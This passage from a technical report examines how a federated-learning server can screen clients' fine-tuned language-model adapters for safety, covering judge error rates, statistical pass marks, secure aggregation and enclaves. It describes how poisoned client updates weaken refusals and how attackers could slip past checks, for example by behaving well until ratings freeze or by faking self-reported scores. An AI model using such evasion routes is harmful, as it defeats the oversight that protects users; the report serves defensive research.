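People's preferences also cover more than safety. Ye and colleagues trained one Llama 2 federation on LMSYS-Chat and another on WildChat, with no attackers in either. The WildChat model had a slightly higher reward-model score, at −1.63 against −1.72, but MD-Judge rated 43.27% of its answers safe, against 66.15% for the LMSYS-Chat model. The WildChat model also scored higher for helpfulness, so its higher reward score may reflect better writing.

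### A general guard model

Companies use guard models to screen live conversations with chatbots, and a server can use one as a judge. Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta fine-tuned to recognise a standard list of hazards from MLCommons. It takes the query and the answer and returns a safe or unsafe label, plus a hazard category if unsafe. The category helps identify what kind of harm a client has introduced.

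Llama Guard 3 does well on conventional test material. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the harmful answers and flagged 12% of the safe ones. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed half of the harmful answers. With only 50 answers of each kind, a single answer changes a rate by two percentage points, so small differences between judges mean little.

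Noh and Baek got a very different result from the same guard. They ran Llama Guard 3 on their training data from SQuARe, a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable responses. It found 0.5% of the unsafe items, about 30 out of 6,000. Its accuracy was still 70.1%, because it labelled almost everything safe and 70% of the data was safe. After they fine-tuned it on 20,000 further SQuARe items, half of them unsafe, its recall (the share of unsafe items it found) rose to 73.7%. Its precision (the share of flagged items that were unsafe) was 56.7%, so more than four in ten of the items it flagged were safe.

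A recall of 0.5% is too low to be explained by mistakes on borderline cases. The most likely explanation is that Llama Guard and SQuARe define harm differently. Biased or controversial remarks, and one-sided advice like that in the stock example, may not fit any of Llama Guard's hazard categories. AdvBench requests fit them much better. Noh and Baek were also testing a different safeguard, a filter for clients' training data, so Llama Guard was labelling recorded responses rather than answers that client models had just produced. Its error rates in a screening test could be much better, or worse in some other way.

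### The same models under different judges

The next table shows scores from three of these judges for the same federated models on AdvBench. The first two rows come from Tao and colleagues, and the others from Ye and colleagues. Rule and MD-Judge scores are percentages of safe answers.

| Global model | Rule | MD-Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, WildChat, no malicious clients | 84.81 | 53.85 | −1.80 |
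| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat, no malicious clients | 97.31 | 95.00 | −0.79 |
| Llama 2-7B, LMSYS-Chat, no malicious clients | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 |
| Llama 2-7B, LMSYS-Chat, 3 malicious clients in 10 | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 |
| The same attacked model after repair by the server | 77.31 | 84.23 | −0.99 |

In the first row, the two judges' scores differ by 31 percentage points even though no client was malicious. Of the 520 answers, Rule labels 441 (85%) safe and MD-Judge labels 280 (54%) safe, so with a pass mark of 80% the model would pass only under Rule. The server can't correct for this by subtracting 31 points from every Rule score, because the gap for Qwen is only about two points.

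A pass mark set for one judge can't be reused for another either. When two of ten clients were malicious, the Llama model trained on WildChat scored 52.50% by Rule, almost exactly what MD-Judge gave the same federation with no malicious clients.

The last three rows are more troubling because the judges disagree about which model is safer. A server can allow for a judge that is always too lenient or always too strict, but not for one that ranks clients in the wrong order. Rule scores the model from the honest federation more than five points above the repaired one, while MD-Judge scores the repaired model 18 points higher. Ye and colleagues repaired the attacked model by fine-tuning it on data from another language model, including harmless replies to harmful requests. Those replies may refuse requests without the stock phrases, which would explain why Rule gives the repaired model a lower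 score.

### From error rates to a client's score

A little algebra shows what a judge's mistakes do to the safe-response rate. Let t be the true share of safe answers, r the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches (its recall), and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is

s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + (r − f)t

The judge therefore shrinks every real difference between two models to r − f times its true size. Even a perfectly safe model scores only 1 − f.

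Noh and Baek's fine-tuned guard has an r of 73.7%. They don't give f, but their other figures imply it was about 24%. The table applies three sets of error rates to the invented round with the clinic, the software firm and the forum company. The percentages in that example serve as the true values.

| Model | True rate | Llama Guard 3, error rates on SQuARe | After fine-tuning on SQuARe | Llama Guard 3, error rates from Eiras and colleagues |
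|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model sent out | 95% | over 99.9% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| Clinic | 94% | over 99.9% | 73.0% | 83.0% |
| Software firm | 89% | 99.9% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Forum company | 42% | 99.7% | 47.2% | 39.3% |

With the first set of rates, screening does nothing, because the forum company's model gives 116 unsafe answers out of 200 and the judge would catch fewer than one of them on average. With either of the other two sets, all three clients fail a fixed pass mark of 85%, including the clinic, which did nothing wrong.

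Measuring the drop from the global model's score works better, because the same errors affect both scores. With a limit of five points, the forum company still fails by a wide margin under the second and third sets of rates. But the software firm's real drop of six points shows up as only three with the fine-tuned guard, so the firm now passes.

### Judging fine-tuned models

These calculations assume that every client has the same r and f. Real clients may differ, because training on private data changes both the style of a model's answers and which requests it refuses.

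To test the effect of style alone, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 labelled answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators confirmed that nearly all the answers remained as harmful or harmless as before. In the storytelling style, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of harmful answers, up from 12%, and its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 was steadier, though its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference.

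If two clients' models each gave 150 safe answers and 50 harmful ones, the HarmBench judge's figures imply that the client with the plain style would score 61.5% and the one with the storytelling style 73.5%. The two are equally dangerous, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from writing style. Comparing each client with the global model doesn't remove this error, since training on fiction may change a client's style.

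Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to answer questions properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, two of which, ARC and BoolQ, call for a single letter or word as the answer. Some of the resulting models answered safety benchmark questions the same way. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though replying "B" to a dangerous request is useless but harmless. Screening could therefore wrongly exclude a school that trained its model on multiple-choice quizzes.

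Phrase matching would not help the school, because "B" contains no refusal phrase and counts as compliance. On the control questions, the same rule would err in the model's favor by counting "B" as a useful answer. The server therefore needs a separate check that the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, in their case GPT-2. Lee and colleagues accept an answer as a coherent refusal only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. A server could apply a similar test using the base model it already has.

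Judges can give different results even when the answers are coherent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with free-form answers, Llama Guard's harmfulness rates did not match those of the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures whether the model complied. A reply that explains the risks of a dangerous request and gives only general information may count as compliance without being harmful. The server's operator has to decide whether such replies are acceptable before choosing a judge.

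*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic figures. It compared the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. When the harmful queries were undisguised, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

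Those figures exaggerate the problem for screening. The audit used only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and human readers found just 1,437 of them harmful. Some of the attacks generated thousands of answers and kept the ones that a judge rated harmful. Plain refusals, which are easy to label and make up most of a safe model's answers, hardly appear in this sample. The audit is better evidence about borderline answers, which a client may produce often when its refusals have only begun to weaken.

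Taking a vote among several judges may not fix these errors, because in the same audit the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. A more dependable way to find r and f is to have people label a random sample of the client models' own answers. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as safe, because only those can contain harm it missed. It should also cover several clients, in case the judge works well on the clinic's answers but badly on the forum company's.

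## Setting the pass mark

A server that screens clients can fail an honest client whose update would have done no harm (a false exclusion) or accept a malicious client (a miss). A stricter pass mark reduces misses but increases false exclusions. The best pass mark depends on how much scores vary among honest clients and how many clients are malicious.

### Sampling error

Any list of harmful queries is a small sample of the harmful requests that people could make. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an endless supply of similar ones. On that assumption, a safe-response rate s measured on m queries has a standard error of

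SE = √(s(1 − s)/m)

and the measured rate lies within about two standard errors of the true one 95% of the time. At a rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 queries and about 1.75 with AdvBench's 520. A client whose true rate is 80% could therefore score anything from 72% to 88% on 100 queries. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

The formula assumes that the queries are independent, which near-copies are not. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of four that always got the same verdict, they would count as only 130 independent prompts, and the standard error would double from 1.75 to 3.5 points. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple formula's on one reading test with several questions about each passage.

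Randomness in the answers adds to the error. Repeating each query reduces this error but not the error that comes from the choice of queries. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per query cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

Always taking the most probable next token removes the randomness, but Miller advises against changing a model's settings just to get steadier scores. Under this setting, a client model that normally gives a harmful answer to some query 40% of the time may count as safe on that query, even though its users would still get the harmful answer at that rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a fine-tuned model asked for insults aimed at Asian students rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

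### Comparing two models on the same queries

The server can run the same queries on the global model it sent out and on each local model it receives, then compare their answers query by query. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, but this affects both models alike, so much of the sampling error cancels in the comparison.

Let b be the number of queries that the global model answered safely and the local model did not, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The fall in the safe-response rate is d = (b − c)/m. For verdicts of 0 or 1, Miller's formula for paired differences comes to almost exactly

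SE(d) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

In the invented round, the global model gave 190 safe answers out of 200 and the software firm's model gave 178, a fall of six points. Suppose that on the shared set of queries the firm's model lost 14 safe answers and gained two. The standard error of the fall is then 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 if the two models had answered separate sets of 200 queries. The fall is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the clinic's model lost five safe answers and gained three, its fall of one point has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance.

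In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. This equals 2.8 standard errors, or about 5.5 points for the firm's model. With Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest reliably detectable change was 11 to 23 points. In a worked example by Miller, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. A server that permits a two-point fall but uses only 200 queries would mostly react to noise.

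A fixed query set has the same gaps in every test. A client that teaches the model something harmful that no query covers will pass every round. Chance errors tend to average out over 30 tests of a client, but this error doesn't. An honest client can also be misjudged repeatedly. If a law firm's ordinary casework leads its model to answer five particular queries, those five will count against it every time.

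The server could instead draw a new test set from a larger pool each round and test the global model and all the local models on it. The comparison within each round would still be paired, and the gaps in the test set's coverage would change between rounds. The server would have to retest the global model each round, because its score on the previous set would not be comparable with the local models' scores on the new one.

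### How many failed clients are malicious

Suppose a test catches 95% of malicious clients and fails 5% of honest ones. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 client tests.

| Share of clients that are malicious | Malicious clients failed | Honest clients failed | Share of failed clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 89% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
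| 1% | 9.5 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 16% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows, but when malicious clients are rare, 5% of the honest clients outnumber all the malicious ones. For 89% of failed clients to be malicious in the last row, the test could fail no more than about one honest client in 840.

Tao and colleagues' detector shows the same effect in practice, although it classifies weight updates rather than answers. In tests with harmful data from BeaverTails and honest data from LMSYS-Chat, one version caught every malicious update, whether two or five of the ten clients were malicious. It wrongly flagged 13% of honest updates with two malicious clients and 14% with five, but the share of flagged updates that were malicious rose from 70% to 89%. If only 1% of updates were malicious, that share would be about 7%.

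In most published experiments, 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, so the detectors look more precise than they would in a federation where attacks are rare.

Errors also accumulate over a training run. With three clients in each of 100 rounds, the server carries out 300 tests. If three of ten clients are malicious, the server would, on average, test malicious clients 90 times and miss them four or five times, and test honest clients 210 times and wrongly exclude them 10 or 11 times. In a federation of 100 clients with one attacker, it would test the attacker three times on average and miss it at least once in about one run out of seven. It would also wrongly exclude honest clients about 15 times, as it would with no attacker.

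In a federation of ten, each client faces about 30 tests. If the errors were independent, an honest client would have a 79% chance of failing at least once, so a rule that expelled clients after a single failure would expel most of the honest ones. With a fixed query set, the errors probably aren't independent, and all 15 false exclusions might fall on one client that has unusual data and fails half of its tests.

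The software library *evalci* (2026), which is for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections for repeated testing. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. Both need a complete batch of results, but the server has to decide at the end of every round. It can instead use a cruder correction, dividing the permitted error rate by the planned number of tests. With 300 tests and a 5% limit on the chance of any false exclusion, each test may fail an honest client at most once in 6,000 times.

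The corrected limit leads to many more misses. Suppose the standard error is two points and honest clients' true rates do not fall. A limit of 3.3 points then gives a false-exclusion rate of 5%, and the server has a 91% chance of catching a client whose true rate falls by six points. With the corrected limit of 7.2 points, that chance is only 28%.

### What honest training does to the score

These calculations allow only for chance. Honest training also changes the model, so with enough queries the server could detect a trivial fall in almost any honest client's model. Setting the pass mark therefore requires knowing how large a fall honest training can cause.

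A single minimum score won't work for every federation. Without attackers, Tao and colleagues' Llama 3.1-8B federations scored 75.77% on MD-Judge with LMSYS-Chat data and 53.85% with WildChat data, so a minimum of 70% would pass one and fail the other. A minimum of 60% would still fail the WildChat model, but it would pass their Qwen2.5-7B model with two malicious clients in ten, which scored 66.92% with LMSYS-Chat data. Ye and colleagues' attack-free Llama 2 federation similarly scored 66.15% with LMSYS-Chat data but only 42.12% when half of the data were programming examples.

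All of these scores are for finished global models, and neither group reports the starting model's score, so the results don't show how much safety honest training removed. They also don't show how much scores vary between individual clients, which the server needs to know to set a pass mark. Nobody seems to have published that spread, and it could be wider than the differences between global models suggest, because averaging smooths out some of the differences between clients.

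Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how much harmless training can change a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained two small models, from Meta and Mistral, on two harmless instruction datasets, with five random seeds for each run. Every open model complied with more harmful requests afterwards. In the most extreme case, models from two runs with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. Two honest clients with identical data could therefore differ by nine percentage points because of the random seed and the randomness in their models' answers.

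The same experiments suggest that a strict pass mark could exclude the honest clients whose data differ most from what the model has already learned. Those may be the clients most valuable to the federation. The smaller model lost far less safety when it trained on its own answers to the questions than when it trained on human-written answers, so the unfamiliar content or style of the data seems to cause most of the loss.

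Kaplan fine-tuned two chatbots on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, fell by 31 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it fell by nine points, which was within the noise. The comparison was exploratory, and the Llama result is close to the smallest change the test could reliably detect. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, even scored Llama's answers to harmful requests slightly higher after the training. But a medical client that behaved like Qwen without reasoning would fail almost any sensible pass mark.

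In one round, clients in the federated experiments train much less than Kaplan's models did, which went through 12,000 examples, counting repeats. A client in the set-up of Ye and colleagues takes ten steps with 16 examples each, or 160 examples, before the server averages its model with others. Its fall in one round should be far smaller, although small falls can add up over 100 rounds.

Before training begins, an operator could measure how much scores vary among honest clients. The server would train 40 simulated clients on different kinds of harmless public data, for the same number of steps as a real client, and test each on the query set. If it allowed any drop in score up to the third largest, two of the 40, or 5%, would fail. The estimate would be rough because it depends on the few largest drops, and real private data may be more unusual than any public dataset. Testing one unchanged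 model twice would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Kaplan tested 40 versions of the two models twice on 180 questions about self-interest, and each version's two scores typically differed by about three points.

The pass mark also has to depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In Kaplan's tests, reasoning hid much of the damage that harmful advice had done to Qwen3.5-9B. One version had trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful and another on correct advice only. The graded judge found no difference between their answers to harmful requests when reasoning was on, but scored the first version 1.43 points lower on the seven-point scale when it was off. A server that screens such a model should test it with reasoning on and off and set a separate mark for each.

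### Placing the mark between honest and malicious clients

If the server knew both spreads, it could calculate the best limit. Let h(d) be how often an honest client shows a fall of d, and g(d) how often a malicious client does. Let π be the share of clients that are malicious, and suppose that a miss costs λ times as much as a false exclusion. The expected cost is lowest if the server fails a client whenever

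g(d) / h(d) > (1 − π) / (λπ)

The left side measures how strongly the fall points to a malicious client, and the right side sets how strong that evidence has to be. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the right side is 2.3 when 30% of clients are malicious and 99 when 1% are.

Suppose, for illustration, that falls average one point among honest clients and 11 points among malicious clients, and that both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of three points.

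| Malicious clients | Cost of a miss | Best limit on the fall | False exclusions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | same as a false exclusion | 6.8 points | 3% of honest clients | 8% of malicious clients |
| 1% | same as a false exclusion | 10.1 points | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% | 20 times as high | 7.4 points | 2% | 12% |

When attackers are rare and missing one counts as no worse than excluding an honest client, the best limit lets more than a third of attackers through. Few operators would accept that, because a false exclusion wastes one client's work for a round, while a miss can make the model less safe for everyone. If a miss counts as 20 times worse than a false exclusion, the best limit moves most of the way back to where it was with 30% malicious clients.

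An operator rarely knows π, and the two groups may not be so distinct. A client whose staff exchange angry emails, as in an example from Zhu and colleagues, may send a harmful update without meaning to. Failing that client wouldn't count as a false exclusion. Its score would probably lie between the two groups, where mistakes are most likely whatever the limit.

### When the model sent out is already unsafe

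A fixed minimum can fail a client for a weakness in the model it received. If earlier attacks have lowered the global model's score to 80%, a clinic that returns a model scoring 79% and an attacker that returns one scoring 70% both miss a minimum of 85%. The server can't tell from the scores alone who did the damage, which is known as the attribution problem.

Measuring how far each client's rate falls below that of the global model it received separates the clinic from the attacker here, because the clinic's rate falls by one point and the attacker's by ten. Separating them becomes harder as the global model gets worse. The attacked Llama models of Tao and colleagues all ended at about 21% or less. A client that starts from a model at 20% can't lower the rate by more than 20 points, however harmful its data, so a limit on the fall that worked well at the start of training may miss that client.

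The server could instead measure the share of the global model's safe answers that a client has lost, which is b divided by the number of those answers. A client that lowers the safe-answer rate from 20% to 12% has reduced it by only eight points but has lost at least two fifths of the safe answers. The drawback is a larger sampling error, because at a 20% rate, only 40 of 200 queries count towards the measure.

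Another approach is to give every client a clean starting point for the test. Tao and colleagues' detector, which used weight updates, became less precise over the rounds as the global model changed. They then had each client train a second, "shadow" adapter that stayed separate from the global model and served only for detection, and precision stayed at or near 100%. A server that screens with queries could query a similar adapter, trained from the original safe model, so that weaknesses inherited from the global model would not affect the score. But each client would have to train two adapters, and a malicious client could train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data.

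A third reference could follow Kaplan's experiments, which compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct advice because fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals. The server could likewise train a reference client on harmless public data, starting from the current global model and taking the same number of steps as the other clients. Subtracting the reference client's fall from each other client's would remove the damage inherited from the global model and the typical effect of honest training. A client with unusual but harmless data would still look worse than the reference.

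### Absolute, relative and cumulative marks

The next table applies four rules to invented cases. The first sets a minimum rate of 85%. The second permits a fall of five points from the model sent out. The third fails a client that scores more than five points below the median client in the round. The fourth adds up a client's falls over time, subtracting an allowance of 2.5 points for each test, and fails the client when its total exceeds ten. (The total never drops below zero, so a client can't save up credit for a later attack.)

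| Case | Minimum of 85% | Fall of at most 5 | Within 5 of the median | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client gets an unsafe model at 80% and returns 79% | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Honest clients all lower the rate from 95% to 88% | pass | fail | pass | fail at the third test |
| Attacker lowers the rate by 4 points each time, starting from 95% | passes at first | passes | passes if others barely change | fails at the seventh test |
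| Two attackers among three clients lower the rate from 95% to 60% | fail | fail | pass | fail at the first test |

Each rule gets at least one case wrong. The minimum score rejects the first client for damage its model inherited, and the limit on how far the score may fall passes an attacker who does the damage gradually.

Comparison with the other clients handles the first two cases well, because all clients in a round start from the same model and shared effects cancel. It works badly with small rounds. If the server draws three clients out of ten, malicious clients form the majority in 7% of rounds when two of the ten are malicious and in half when five are. In the last row of the table, the median client is an attacker, and the honest client's higher score doesn't count against anyone. The server could compare each client's fall with those from the last 20 rounds, which would give it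 about 60 falls instead of three.

A server that compares clients also has to avoid failing one merely because one has to rank last. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test to several models that answer the same questions. The server could first use such a test to check whether the clients differ by more than chance, and look for the worst one only if they do. However, three honest clients that are very different could also differ by more than chance, so the result would not show that any client intended harm.

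The running total is the only one of the four rules designed to catch a slow decline. The attacker in the third row adds 1.5 points to its total at each test, which takes it over the limit of ten at the seventh. With ten clients and three per round, this would happen at about round 23, after six harmful updates had gone into the global model. A lower limit would catch the attacker sooner but exclude more honest clients. The allowance also needs care, because an honest client that lowers the rate by three points every time adds half a point per test and is wrongly excluded at the 21st.

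Tao and colleagues keep a similar running record, based on weight updates. One version of their defence classifies every local training step as benign or malicious and adds the results to two tallies for the client. Before each addition it multiplies the old tallies by 0.95, so evidence counts half as much after the client has taken part in about 13 more rounds. The client's weight in the average depends on its share of benign steps. A server could add the results of harmful queries to such tallies, so that a client that failed once by chance could recover. Tao and colleagues froze the ratings after 20 rounds because their detector was becoming less reliable, so a client could behave well for 20 rounds, then turn malicious and keep its good rating.

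A record of past falls would also help with attribution. For each accepted client, the server could multiply the fall, dₖ, by the client's share in the average, pₖ, and add up the results over the run. If the global model dropped below its minimum, the operator could see which clients had contributed most. The totals would be only approximate, because the behaviour of the averaged model doesn't change in proportion to the clients' shares.

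## What the server must be able to see, and what the test costs

To compute a client's safe-response rate, the server has to load that client's adapter separately and generate answers with the resulting model. Many federations use cryptography to prevent this kind of access, because a single update can reveal some of the client's data. An operator who wants to screen clients must either give up some of that protection or find a way to run the test without seeing the updates.

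### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) does this with random masks. For every weight, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel out in the sum.

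Suppose the clinic, the software firm and the forum company hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2. The clinic and the firm agree on 5, the clinic and the forum company on 8, and the firm and the forum company on 3. The clinic sends 4 + 5 + 8 = 17, the firm sends 7 − 5 + 3 = 5, and the forum company sends 2 − 8 − 3 = −9. The server adds these up and gets 13, the correct total, but it can't work out what each client started with. (In the real protocol, numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock, so every masked value looks completely random.)

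If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its secrets into shares and gives one to every other client, so the remaining clients can together reconstruct the missing masks. A dishonest server could abuse this by pretending a client had dropped out, so each client also adds a second mask of its own. The other clients will help remove either kind of mask for a given client, but never both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that it multiplies the data each client sends by 1.73 in one case and 1.98 in the other.

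A server that loaded a masked adapter into the base model would get only gibberish.

### Averaging encrypted adapters

*FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each client trains an adapter, sets its smallest weights to zero and encrypts the rest, which takes about 15 seconds. The server averages the encrypted adapters using only the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. A trusted party with the secret key then decrypts the average.

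The screening test can't run as described in this system because the server never has a readable adapter from any one client. The server can load and query the global model once someone has decrypted it. In principle, it could also generate answers from a client's encrypted adapter, but that would take far more computation than adding adapters together, and the answers would be encrypted as well.

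The system's privacy depends on who holds the secret key. Mia and Amini decrypted the averaged weights at the server in their experiments to measure the model's performance. A server that kept that key could also decrypt and screen each client's adapter, but then the encryption would no longer protect clients from the server. Mia and Amini note that someone might extract private information from adapters during evaluation by the server.

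### What a server can learn from one update

McMahan and colleagues noticed the simplest leak, in which a client's update reveals the words its user typed. With secure aggregation, the server would learn only that at least one user in the round had typed them. For larger models, Mia and Amini cite attacks that can often reconstruct training examples from a single update.

An attack called ProjRes tests whether a client trained on a particular record. That fact alone can be sensitive, for instance if the record belongs to a patient at an addiction clinic. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) explains how the attack works. When a layer trains on a record, the gradient contains a trace of the layer's internal representation of that record. The server computes the representation of the record being tested and measures how much of it lies outside the space that the client's gradients span. If little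 does, the client probably trained on the record. The attack works on adapters and doesn't need the model's answers.

The server could also prompt the clinic's local model directly. Language models sometimes memorise training text, so a server that can test the model with harmful prompts could also try to extract information about patients. In ordinary federated learning, the server already receives every update and could do all of this without the screening test. The test therefore reduces privacy mainly in federations that would otherwise use secure aggregation.

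Jiang and Shen's defence might reduce that privacy risk while still letting the server test each adapter. For LoRA, the matrix A is computed from public data and frozen, and clients train only B. In most of their experiments, the ProjRes attack then performed about as well as random guessing, with little loss of task performance. However, they tested the defence on BERT and GPT-2, two small, older models, and it targets only one type of attack. Clients can instead add random noise to their updates, but strong noise makes the model worse, and the server would be testing the noisy updates.

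### Testing the combined model

With secure aggregation, the server can still test the new global model on the harmful queries and discard the round if the model fails. This needs no additional access, but it doesn't identify the client responsible, and it also discards the honest clients' updates. If two of ten clients are malicious and the server draws three per round, 53% of rounds include at least one malicious client. If the test were sensitive enough to catch every such round, the server would discard more than half of the training.

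The server can get some idea of which clients are responsible by recording who took part in the bad rounds. *Detect & Score*, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, describes a scoring method called Quality Inference that does this. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one. If a round doesn't improve the model, its clients lose a point. Because the server keeps drawing different combinations of clients, those that do damage should gradually end up with lower scores than the rest. To use this for safety, the server would have to tolerate small drops in the refusal rate, since honest training isn't expected to raise it.

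### Testing small groups

The server can narrow the search for harmful client models by running secure aggregation separately in several overlapping groups of clients and testing each group's combined model. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples to save tests. It works with any test of a combined model, so a server could check how each one responds to harmful queries.

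Suppose five clients are tested in three groups: clients 1, 3 and 4; clients 2, 4 and 5; and clients 1, 4 and 5. If only the first group fails, every client except client 3 is cleared, because each of the others belongs to a group that passed. But if client 4 is malicious, all three groups fail, and the server can't tell from the results who is responsible. When every group fails, FedGT flags every client as malicious.

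The overlap also weakens privacy. If the server subtracts the third group's sum from the first group's, only the difference between the updates of clients 3 and 5 remains. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that the protection equals that of secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients that the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group sums. Here r is two, although each group has three members. The usual round of three clients is too small for this method, because the server could calculate every individual update from the sums of all three possible pairs.

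*Detect & Score* points out a further risk in repeating group tests. Late in training, a client's local model barely changes between rounds, so the server may be able to isolate it by combining sums from different rounds, even if the sums from any single round would not reveal it.

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers. In the skin-lesion test, repeated testing raised FedGT's F1 score to 0.61, while Quality Inference, adapted to compare groups, reached 0.91. Testing with harmful queries might score lower than either, because averaging within a group dilutes a malicious client's effect on the answers.

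### Testing inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program loaded there. Clients can check this statement and then send their adapters, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program could test each adapter, average the accepted ones and release only the new global model.

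In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for model developers and auditors who don't trust each other. The developer's weights and the auditor's test questions both stay secret, and the enclave publishes a signed score. Used for screening, such a system would keep the harmful queries hidden from clients. The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1-8B on ordinary processor cores at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an L40S graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave, and cost about 48 times as much per token.

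Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which removes most of that penalty. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% on two models. For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 1% to 3% with a careful set-up and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their lower figure needs independent confirmation. None of these studies timed a whole screening round, but a 21% loss in throughput would lengthen the test by only about a quarter.

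Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. If only one client passes, as in the invented round with a permitted fall of five points, the new global model would also reveal that client's update, which the enclave was supposed to hide. The program should therefore release an average only when some minimum number of clients have passed.

### Proofs and self-reported scores

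A client could in theory run the test itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The client would have to prove that its adapter gave certain answers, that the judge scored them correctly, and that the same adapter went into the masked sum. The server would not need to trust the client or special hardware. But Schnabl and colleagues say that such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, which was already very slow. The client would also have to know the queries, though the server could withhold them until the client had committed to an adapter.

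Screening takes much less work if the server accepts the clients' own test results without checking them. *Federated LLM Guardrails Benchmarking*, by the developer aramasethu, is an app for Flower, a software framework for federated learning. Each client runs tests on its own prompts from healthcare, finance or law, keeps the prompts, and sends the server only totals, such as accuracy and the number of false alarms. The default setup has three clients with 20 prompts each and uses simple text patterns for the checks. The app tests guardrails, the filters that catch dangerous requests, rather than the clients' trained models, but a federation could collect safe-response rates in the same way.

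A malicious client's own test report proves very little, because the client controls the computer that produces it. The client can make up a number, or run the test on the clean global model it received and then submit a poisoned adapter. Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual adapters, so it can't repeat the test on them.

Self-testing is more useful against accidents. A clinic that discovers it has unknowingly weakened its model's refusals has good reason to report the problem or fix it before sending anything. Much of the harmful material in private data may come from clients like this, so a federation of trusted partners could catch many of these problems with self-testing alone.

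### The cost of testing every client

In the standard experiment, the server draws three clients in each of 100 rounds. If it puts all 520 AdvBench queries to each local model, it has to generate and judge

520 × 3 × 100 = 156,000 answers

At 256 tokens per answer, that is about 40 million tokens. Refusals are often only a sentence or two, so the total may be much lower while the models remain safe. But a server that measures drops in the rate must also test the global model in each round, which adds 52,000 answers.

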